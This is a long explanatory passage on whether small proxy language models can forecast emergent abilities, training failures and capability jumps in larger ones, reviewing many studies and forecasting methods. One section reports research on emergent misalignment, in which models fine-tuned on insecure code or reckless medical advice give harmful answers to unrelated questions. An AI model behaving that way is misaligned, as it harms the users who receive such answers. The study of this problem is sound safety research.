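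König and colleagues offer a way to judge what such experiments establish. They treat each one as an attempt to measure the effect of a change in how a model is trained:

effect = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe, a is the change, y(a) is the outcome with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome without it. E is the average over random variation, such as different seeds. In Olsson and colleagues' experiment, a was a redesign of attention heads that let one-layer models copy, and y was the gain from a longer text.

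König and colleagues then ask four questions, taken from the social sciences:

- Statistical validity: would the result hold up if someone repeated the runs?
- Internal validity: did the change cause the difference in outcome?
- External validity: would the effect be the same under the recipe of interest, such as a frontier model's?
- Construct validity: do the change and the outcome match what the question is about?

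Experiments on small proxy models can have good statistical conclusion validity and internal validity, because researchers can train many models and change one thing at a time. They usually have good construct validity too, provided they use the original change and the original outcome. Their main weakness is external validity. More experiments on small models can't show whether a finding holds in larger ones, so someone has to train a larger model to check.

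Sometimes the larger model behaves as predicted. König and colleagues cite the developers of a 67-billion-parameter model, who accurately predicted its performance from proxy models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But predictions often fail when the training data or other parts of the recipe change. Emergent abilities are harder to predict, because a proxy below the threshold doesn't have them at all.

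By these standards, Hong and Hong's experiment is strongest on statistical validity, since all five seeds agreed. It is weaker on the other three, because they varied only the seed, measured only word statistics and used one model size.

### The order in which skills appear

The broadest comparison across model sizes concerns the order of learning. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that models learn simple skills before the combinations built from them, in an order that is stable across models and training data.

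They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, putting it into capitals or naming a country's capital city. They then chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". They gave all 91 tasks to checkpoints of ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first passed 80 per cent accuracy on each task.

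The models learned the tasks in a similar order. They learned copying early, then changing case, then changing word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. For each of the 45 pairs of models, Liu and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

Part of that agreement may come from tasks that the models never learned. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks that a model had not learned by the end as tied for last. Suppose that two models both failed to learn the same 30 of the 91 tasks, and that the order in which they learned the other 61 was random. The rank correlation would still be about 0.69, because the same 30 tasks would be tied for last in both models. The size of this effect depends on how many tasks went unlearned.

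Size also seems to matter more than model family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B, which a different developer trained on different data, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The lowest correlation, 0.64, is between the smallest model and the largest. If agreement keeps falling as the size gap widens, a small model's order will be a poor guide to a frontier model's.

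The correlations dropped substantially when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed threshold. They argue that the fixed threshold is better because a weak model can reach a large fraction of a very low best score without being able to do the task.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than the tasks it was built from, as the hypothesis predicts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter.

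Liu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the learning curve of a composite task without using its scores. For each task, they computed a function vector, an average of the network's internal activity while it performs the task correctly. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. They reconstructed the missing curve fairly well from the vectors and curves of the other tasks, with an average R² between about 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. But they could compute a function vector only from correct answers, so this method can't forecast a skill a model doesn't yet have.

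These results don't show whether the skills appeared suddenly. The study used about 20 checkpoints per model, spaced tens of billions of tokens apart. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, so they could form entirely between two checkpoints.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Two models can learn a skill at the same time and still carry it out differently. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) checked for such differences by searching Pythia models for circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of connected parts that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. They tested each candidate circuit by feeding the rest of the network misleading information, and accepted it if the circuit alone still achieved at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

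They chose four tasks that small models can learn. One is the task with John and Mary that Baherwani and colleagues also used, in which John gives someone a drink and the model should predict "Mary". In Pythia-160M, the circuit for this task works in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from John.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

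Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters use much the same algorithm, although the larger ones also have heads that specialise in spotting repeated words. Tigges and colleagues tested each step of the algorithm by disabling the relevant heads. This generally did over 50 per cent as much damage as disabling every part that could affect the step, and over 70 per cent as much for the last step. These percentages stayed stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

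The individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as going from "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that role late in training just as another head took it over. The model's performance hardly changed. An abrupt change in one component therefore does not by itself show that the model has gained or lost an ability.

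The timing was also similar across sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had found, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues also tested task performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues had seen larger models learn earlier, but this pattern did not continue at the largest sizes. On the task with two names, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

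Tigges and colleagues suggest that the quantization model could explain the similar timing. All Pythia models are trained on the same data, so each pattern appears equally often for every model, and they learn it at about the same point in training.

They caution that they studied one model family and simple tasks, and that a harder task may allow several different algorithms. Their choice of tasks also limits what the study can show about frontier models, because the tasks test skills that small models already have, whereas emergence across scale concerns skills that small models lack.

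### Training failures on a small scale

The most successful transfer from small models to large ones concerns training failures. Teams training large transformers had reported failures with settings that worked in smaller models. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

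One failure starts in the attention heads. A head scores each earlier position by multiplying two lists of numbers, called the query and the key, and adding up the products. If the numbers in both lists double, the score quadruples. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. Scores of 1 and 2 become weights of 27 and 73 per cent, but scores of 100 and 200 give practically all the weight to the second position. When scores grow this large, heads can no longer spread their attention, and the loss starts to rise.

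Engineers had solved this problem in a vision model with 22 billion parameters by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them. The same fix worked in Wortsman and colleagues' small models.

In the other failure, the scores a model uses to compute its next-token probabilities drift to very large negative values. Wortsman and colleagues produced this failure in a model with 2.4 million parameters, smaller than Hong and Hong's. They fixed it with a small penalty that PaLM's developers had used.

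They also predicted that a larger model would fail. For each learning rate, they plotted the largest attention score early in training against model size and extended the curve. Every run with a score above 10,000 had failed, and the extended curve for a learning rate of 0.01 crossed that value at 4.8 billion parameters. They trained a model of that size, and it failed, with a largest attention score close to the predicted one.

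To test whether large scores directly cause the damage, the researchers forced them on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss got worse at a score of around 1,000. At 10,000, it predicted text less well than a model with no attention or MLP layers.

Tracking trends across sizes also showed that, as models grew, the gradients used to adjust the parameters became so small that a constant in the standard training algorithm, 10⁻⁸, began to outweigh them. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

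These results have strong external validity by König and colleagues' standards, because Wortsman and colleagues made a prediction before training the larger model. The prediction worked because they had found an internal quantity that changes smoothly with model size, and the value of that quantity at which training fails. However, the prediction concerned a slow breakdown in training. They didn't study sudden spikes in the loss or try to predict a new ability.

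### Learning from examples in the prompt

The role of induction heads changes with model size. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads play a major part in how both large and small models learn from the text in front of them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with another type, function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

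A function-vector head carries information about which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. Yin and Steinhardt identified such heads in three steps:

1. They gave the model many prompts with solved examples of one task and averaged each head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced one head's output with the average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

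They then disabled each type of head and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in every prompt. Some heads score highly as both types, so they repeated the test while leaving the strongest heads of the other type intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling random heads, but disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally.

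A researcher who studied only that model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in larger ones. But Yin and Steinhardt think a difference in measurement explains more of the disagreement than model size does. Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrows as models grow. Predicting tokens better late in a text is different from learning a task from examples, so this is a problem of construct validity as well as external validity.

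The two types of head also develop differently. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and their strength rises sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads, which matter most in larger models, appear at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and strengthen gradually until the end of training, without a sudden jump. Accuracy on the example-based tasks starts to rise when induction heads appear and then climbs slowly.

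Early induction heads might still be necessary for function-vector heads to form. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

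### Grokking in a 7-billion-parameter model

Grokking in small networks depends on conditions that are rare in the training of large language models, especially many passes through a small dataset. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on most of its text only once.

The researchers used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and four subject areas, including mathematics and programming. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure general ability, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then tested it on benchmarks.

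The model memorised different passages at different times, and its benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after it had memorised enough of them. It had to memorise more passages to improve at mathematics and programming than at common-sense questions. Li and colleagues then matched groups of training passages with similar benchmark questions. Within each pair, accuracy on the questions rose some time after the loss on the passages had settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. They call this delayed rise local grokking. Because the groups improved at different times, the model did not begin to generalise in a single, simultaneous jump as small networks do.

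The local jumps are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so accuracy in each group must rise at about that checkpoint even if the model improves gradually overall. The researchers also concentrated on passages that the model had memorised early, which leaves more time for a delay to appear.

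"Memorised" also has an unusual meaning here, because the loss on a passage can settle before the model has read it, as Li and colleagues point out. A low loss on unread text can't come from memorising that text, so it is already a form of generalisation. Nanda and colleagues' network did not generalise during its long delay.

Results from training on repeated data may not carry over to large-scale pretraining. König and colleagues note that privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same examples many times to study how much it would memorise in pretraining. This overestimates memorisation, because a model that sees an example once, early in pretraining, usually forgets it quickly.

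Li and colleagues did find a gradual internal change in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for any given token. After OLMoE had memorised a set of passages, the routes that similar passages took through the experts became more alike. The correlations between this similarity and benchmark scores were at least 0.92 in absolute value. But they were calculated from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

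### Misalignment during fine-tuning

Safety researchers could study dangerous changes cheaply in small models, provided the changes also occur there. Emergent misalignment is a useful test of whether they do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, when fine-tuned to write insecure code, also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 sentences about subjects such as violence, deception and power, and another AI model graded the answers. They counted a model as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code.

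GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so with both seeds tested. These were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned with only one seed. One of them was the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is just as large, so size isn't the only factor. A lab that used only models with a few billion parameters would probably have concluded that insecure code doesn't cause misalignment.

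When reckless medical advice replaced insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and the effect was stronger in larger ones. Researchers can therefore study this version of the problem in a model with 4 billion parameters. This result is less surprising, though, because bad medical advice is close to the test's questions about harm.

Whether early stopping prevents misalignment depends on the training data. With insecure code, most of the affected models learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while preserving at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. With medical advice, misalignment came much earlier, and stopping early never did both. Someone who tested early stopping only on small models with medical data would have rejected a method that works for insecure code in large models.

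Misalignment can also appear abruptly. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40 and then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. The researchers saved only about eight checkpoints per run, so they could not tell exactly how fast the difference grew.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual pattern. They fine-tuned mainly 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on data such as risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment grew with the logarithm of the fall in training loss.

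The two results may be compatible. Under a logarithmic rule, misalignment increases as much when the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as when it falls from 1 to 0.1. The first tenfold drop covers 91 per cent of the total fall in loss, so the model seems to have almost finished learning the task when only half of the increase in misalignment has occurred. A steady relation between loss and misalignment could therefore look like a late jump on a plot of misalignment against progress on the task. This is a guess, because the two teams used different models and data.

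### How close the tests come to the frontier

None of these pretraining experiments used as much compute as training GPT-3 did. The largest model that Liu and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, and they followed it through its first trillion training tokens. Training it that far takes about 7.8 × 10²² operations, which is a quarter of GPT-3's total and roughly 1/6,400 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits took about 1/100,000 of the compute for Grok 4. The gap in parameters is harder to state because, as König and colleagues note, companies routinely keep the size of their models secret.

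The fine-tuning experiments used much larger models, including GPT-4o and one with 671 billion parameters. But these models were already trained, and the open-weight ones were fine-tuned for about 40 steps, so the experiments show nothing about how abilities form during pretraining.

| Finding | Smallest model | Largest model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn skills in a similar order (Liu and colleagues) | 410 million | 13 billion | Recurs, but agreement is weakest between the smallest and largest models |
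| Simple skills appear after a similar amount of text (Tigges and colleagues) | 70 million | 12 billion | Recurs, though the largest models are not the fastest |
| Models use the same algorithm to pick the right name (Tigges and colleagues) | 160 million | 2.8 billion | Recurs, though individual heads change roles |
| Training fails in known ways, and known remedies work (Wortsman and colleagues) | 2.4 million | 4.8 billion | Recurs; small models need a higher learning rate to show it |
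| Induction heads drive learning from examples (Yin and Steinhardt) | 70 million | 7 billion | Changes; function-vector heads matter more in larger models |
| Generalisation arrives suddenly after memorisation (Li and colleagues) | One-layer transformer | 7 billion | Changes; different material improves at different times |
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 4 billion | 671 billion | Consistent in only two open-weight models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters |
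| Bad medical advice causes broad misalignment (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 4 billion | 671 billion | Recurs at every size, more strongly in larger models |

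## Can small models predict when a larger one will jump?

Developers have to forecast a jump from models that have not jumped yet, and on ordinary tests those models all look equally incapable. If they all score 0 per cent, the scores cannot show whether the ability will appear at the next size or never. König and colleagues raised this objection to proxy models, and Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. They followed models of several sizes through training and tested them on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The larger models improved steadily. The scores of the 1-billion-parameter model were mostly noise and drifted downwards, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that more training makes models worse at mathematics.

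Some developers avoid the problem by using proxies with up to 15 billion parameters, but Koh and colleagues cite a cost of over $50,000 for a single run of a model half that size. With the cheaper methods, researchers look for signs of the ability in models that fail the test.

### Fine-tuning the weaker models

A model that can't do a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt may manage it after fine-tuning on a few hundred. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning moves the point of emergence to weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They used this to forecast where the ability would appear without any fine-tuning:

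1. Take checkpoints of a small model that all score near chance when prompted with a few examples.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, and test them.
3. For each amount of data, describe the scores by a line that is flat and then rises: score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B. L is the pretraining loss, B the starting score, A the slope and E the loss at which the score begins to rise.
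4. Describe how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples: E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C. The researchers estimate all the constants together.
5. Set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. E(D) is then the forecast.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.1, α is 1 and C is 1.7. With 5,000 fine-tuning examples, the ability appears at a loss of 2.55; with 500, it appears at 2.32. For a prompt with five examples, the formula gives 1.86. A team whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could therefore forecast a jump at 1.86, a loss that none of its models has reached.

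Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, and all four forecasts did. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed:

| Task | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the models used in the forecast |
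|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

These leads are less impressive than they look, because a margin of 0.1 in loss is wide. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times the compute, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, even when model size and data grow in balance. In compute, the margin is therefore about as wide as the longest lead, so a guess that the ability was about to appear might also have passed. When the forecasts used all the checkpoints, many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, which is better evidence for the method. On the maths problems, one forecast failed narrowly although another based on less compute had succeeded.

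Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of the problems. The researchers forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the forecast on.

The method needs a task that a weak model can learn from examples. If even the fine-tuned models fail, E can't be fitted. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help less when a model must combine many skills, as an agent does. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability that was already there.

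### Counting rare successes

A model may score zero only because the test was too short. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called PassUntil, in which a model answers the same question repeatedly until it has been right r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, a model whose second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000 has an estimated success rate of 2/40,000, or 0.005 per cent. Hu and colleagues usually stopped at one or two successes and gave up after about 100,000 attempts.

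They then assume that the success rate P rises with the number of parameters N along the same kind of curve that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used for single tokens:

P = exp(−c/N^α)

Under this formula, −ln P shrinks by the same factor each time the model grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Parameters | −ln P | Success rate | Likely score on 100 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
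| 100 million | 10 | 0.0045% | 0 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 0.67% | 0 or 1 |
| 10 billion | 2.5 | 8.2% | about 8 |
| 100 billion | 1.25 | 29% | about 29 |

The ordinary test shows nothing until models reach 10 billion parameters. Repeated sampling measures the first two success rates, though it takes about 44,000 attempts per question for the smallest model. The formula gives the other two rates.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used those with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted the formula either to the average over all questions or to each question separately:

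| Test | Actual | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| Writing programs, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Working out dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result, an error of 0.05 per cent, is the question-by-question forecast in the first row. In the last row, the same method's forecast was 19 per cent too high. The forecasts also covered only a small gap in scale, since the largest model took about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest. The film task is the one that other researchers had called emergent, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model still failed it more than 99 per cent of the time, so Hu and colleagues had forecast a point on the flat part of the curve rather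 than the jump.

Some abilities also grow faster than the formula allows. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, performance improved at an accelerating rate. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for one task. One that improves slowly could produce all the successes in small models, while another, useless at that size, improves quickly and takes over in larger models. A curve fitted to the small models would then describe only the first mechanism and predict the jump at too large a size. Hu and colleagues could fit the accelerating curves afterwards but did not forecast any, and they call their check of this explanation superficial.

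PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guesses would swamp the rare real successes.

### Choosing data without dating a jump

Most research on proxy models has the easier aim of helping developers choose training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It then checked, for each pair of collections, whether the one that produced better small models also produced better 1-billion-parameter models. Comparing models of 150 million parameters picked the right collection in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and used roughly 2 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger models. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better than this comparison.

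The scoring method mattered most on tasks too hard for small models. On two programming tests, choosing a collection by the small models' accuracy was hardly better than guessing, but choosing by the probability they gave to correct answers was right about 80 per cent of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

Koh and colleagues designed rBridge for reasoning tasks like these. A frontier model writes out a solution, and the researchers measure the probability that the small model assigns to each token. They give more weight to tokens to which the frontier model assigned a high probability, so that steps in the argument count for more than formatting. They used proxies with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters to rank the same 25 collections for a target model with 1.2 billion. They ordered 80.8 per cent of pairs correctly, with at least 100 times less compute than other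 measures needed for the same accuracy. But this test used science and common-sense questions, because results on the harder reasoning tests were too noisy at that size.

In a second experiment, Koh and colleagues related a 1-billion-parameter model's rBridge score to the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, including mathematics and coding. The average error was between 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points. However, they fitted the curves to the larger models' own results, holding some back for testing, so they needed trained larger models before they could draw the curves. They also applied a curve fitted on one dataset to another, which saves a developer from training a large model on every dataset but still requires training one on the first.

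*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, published in 2026, describes a method that needs only the text of an expert's solution. Its 80 scores include how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. With proxies of 4 to 90 million parameters, the best score ranked more than 85 per cent of the DataDecide pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. A developer should expect somewhat worse results, because the researchers chose the best of the 80 scores after the fact. A proxy that works for one decision may fail for another. When the researchers ranked 18 finished reasoning models, rBridge had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with the true order, about the same as ordinary loss, while a combination of the new scores reached 0.81.

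Even a perfect ranking of datasets would not predict the model size at which a jump occurs. Suppose tests on small models show that dataset A is better than dataset B for mathematics, and this holds at every size. The ranking is correct whether models trained on A start solving competition problems at 7 billion parameters or at 700 billion. To predict which, a forecaster needs to know what proxy score corresponds to solving the problems, and so far researchers have learned that from models that can already solve some of them.

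### Forecasts that worked and forecasts that failed

The best-known long-range forecast comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code by extending a curve fitted to smaller models. It also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The smaller models used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4.

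OpenAI's coding forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, on which a sudden new ability would have been most visible. It also averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when a model never succeeds. OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend would have given the wrong answer. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a bet has a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $500. It loses $41 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that good bets win and bad bets lose in all the solved examples in the prompt, which encourages a model to judge by the outcome. Larger models had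 done worse on this task than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common irregular trends are. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, scores followed a smooth, predictable curve as the loss fell. The other 28, or 61 per cent, include tasks where scores improved abruptly, but also tasks where scores got worse, went up and down, showed no trend or were too noisy. Whether a task's trend looks smooth or irregular can also depend on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer options, among other differences.

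Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted a simple formula relating accuracy to compute on twelve benchmarks and used it to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on maths word problems. Forecasts that first predicted the model's loss on correct answers and then converted it into accuracy had about three times the error. Using a loss threshold to predict when a jump will happen also takes two stages, so it may be less accurate too.

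The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. They found that the fits become unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. The training data also matters, since scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance when they trained models only on general web pages.

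In a 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues reassessed how far even the loss can be extrapolated. Their scaling law still held at about 60 times the compute of the largest models used to fit it, assuming that data grows in step with model size. Further out, laws fitted to different samples of runs diverged because each implied a different floor for the loss. The choice of floor also changed their comparison of two transformer designs, one of which scaled better over the sizes they tested. The other was predicted to overtake it eventually if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

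| Forecast | Gap in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code (*GPT-4 Technical Report*) | 10,000-fold | Accurate |
| GPT-4's coding scores (*GPT-4 Technical Report*) | 1,000-fold | Mostly accurate; hardest problems left out |
| Final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*) | 18-fold, within one run | Average error 2.4 points, largest 6.9 |
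| Accuracy on twelve benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7-fold | Average error 2 points, for tasks already above chance |
| Loss at which four abilities appear (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9- to 4.3-fold | Within 0.1 |
| Low success rates on generation tasks (Hu and colleagues) | 2.6-fold | Question-by-question errors from 0.05% to 19% of the true rate |

The forecasts that succeeded across large gaps in model scale predicted either loss or performance on tasks that smaller models could already do some of the time. Only Snell and colleagues forecast where an ability would first rise above chance, and they did so across the smallest gaps.

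### Warning signs from tiny models

If scores can't be extrapolated across a threshold, some other measure might change just before it. In Hong and Hong's 3.6-million-parameter model, the variety of misspellings peaked at about step 250. This was too late to serve as a warning, because by their own dating the transition was already under way, and an observer can recognise a peak only after it has passed. The variety of misspellings also hasn't yet predicted anything in a larger model.

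The nearest parallel in large models is Hindsight Neglect, a task on which errors increased with model size until GPT-4. The increase could not have been used to predict the improvement. Scores on some tasks get worse and then recover, but on others researchers have seen only a decline, so a forecaster who has seen only the decline can't tell whether a recovery will follow.

A useful warning sign must also avoid false alarms when no jump is coming. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this for induction heads, which can form only after a model learns to attend to the previous token. The researchers used an early sign of that attention to forecast when induction heads would appear in each training run. They also trained models in which induction heads could never appear, because they had removed the necessary data or changed the architecture. In simple artificial languages,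 the sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs, but in a language where knowing the previous token was useful in itself, it gave a false alarm in all ten. A sign that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms in either case, and it correctly predicted the exact order in which induction heads emerged across the runs.

This is a forecast of a sudden change, but the researchers knew in advance what mechanism would form and what it needed. Wortsman and colleagues' forecast of a training failure also depended on knowing which internal quantity to follow. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the mechanisms a model needs to prove a new theorem or attack a computer network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that without such knowledge, tests of intermediate checkpoints give only limited assurance about the finished model.

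### Four-fold, 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold gaps

Two calculations show how prediction gets harder as the gap between the small and large models grows. In the first, a forecaster knows the exact loss at which an ability appears but estimates a scaling exponent incorrectly. The removable part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, close to what the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues imply, but the forecaster uses −0.17. The second uses the invented PassUntil curve from earlier, with 20 training tokens per parameter, to calculate how often the small model succeeds at a task that the large model gets right half the time.

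| True gap in compute | Gap the forecaster expects | Success rate of the small model |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 43% |
| 1,000-fold | 440-fold | 14% |
| 10-billion-fold | 670-million-fold | 1 in 4.3 billion |

Both calculations overstate how well a forecaster can predict, because they assume that one smooth law holds over the whole range and that the training data stays the same.

A developer with checkpoints just below the threshold can roughly forecast a particular ability over a four-fold gap, if fine-tuning on the task works. An error of 0.1 in the loss could still move the date by about as much as the gap itself, so the forecast might be that the ability will appear in the next model or the one after. The forecast would apply to the base model, and better post-training could make the ability appear sooner. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*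 (2026) accounts for post-training by estimating the performance of the best existing models at a given pretraining compute. That helps with known benchmarks on which such models already differ.

GPT-4 shows that a developer can use small models to forecast the loss of a model trained with 1,000 times more compute, as well as its average scores on tasks the small models sometimes solve. This takes a carefully tuned series of models and an unchanged training method. Outsiders who see only the small models' scores can't assume they can make similar forecasts, because many tasks scale irregularly. If the small models never succeed, even in 100,000 attempts, the forecaster has no basis for predicting when the ability will appear and should not treat the failures as evidence that it is far away.

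Training Grok 4 took 10 billion times as much compute as a run of about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is itself some 450 times what Hong and Hong's run probably used. No forecast in the table above spans more than a 10,000-fold increase in compute. A sudden change in such a small model can suggest a mechanism to look for in larger ones, but it is no basis for predicting when a jump will happen or which ability will improve. A warning sign would first have to predict a jump in a model with ten or a hundred times the compute before it could be trusted for more than that.
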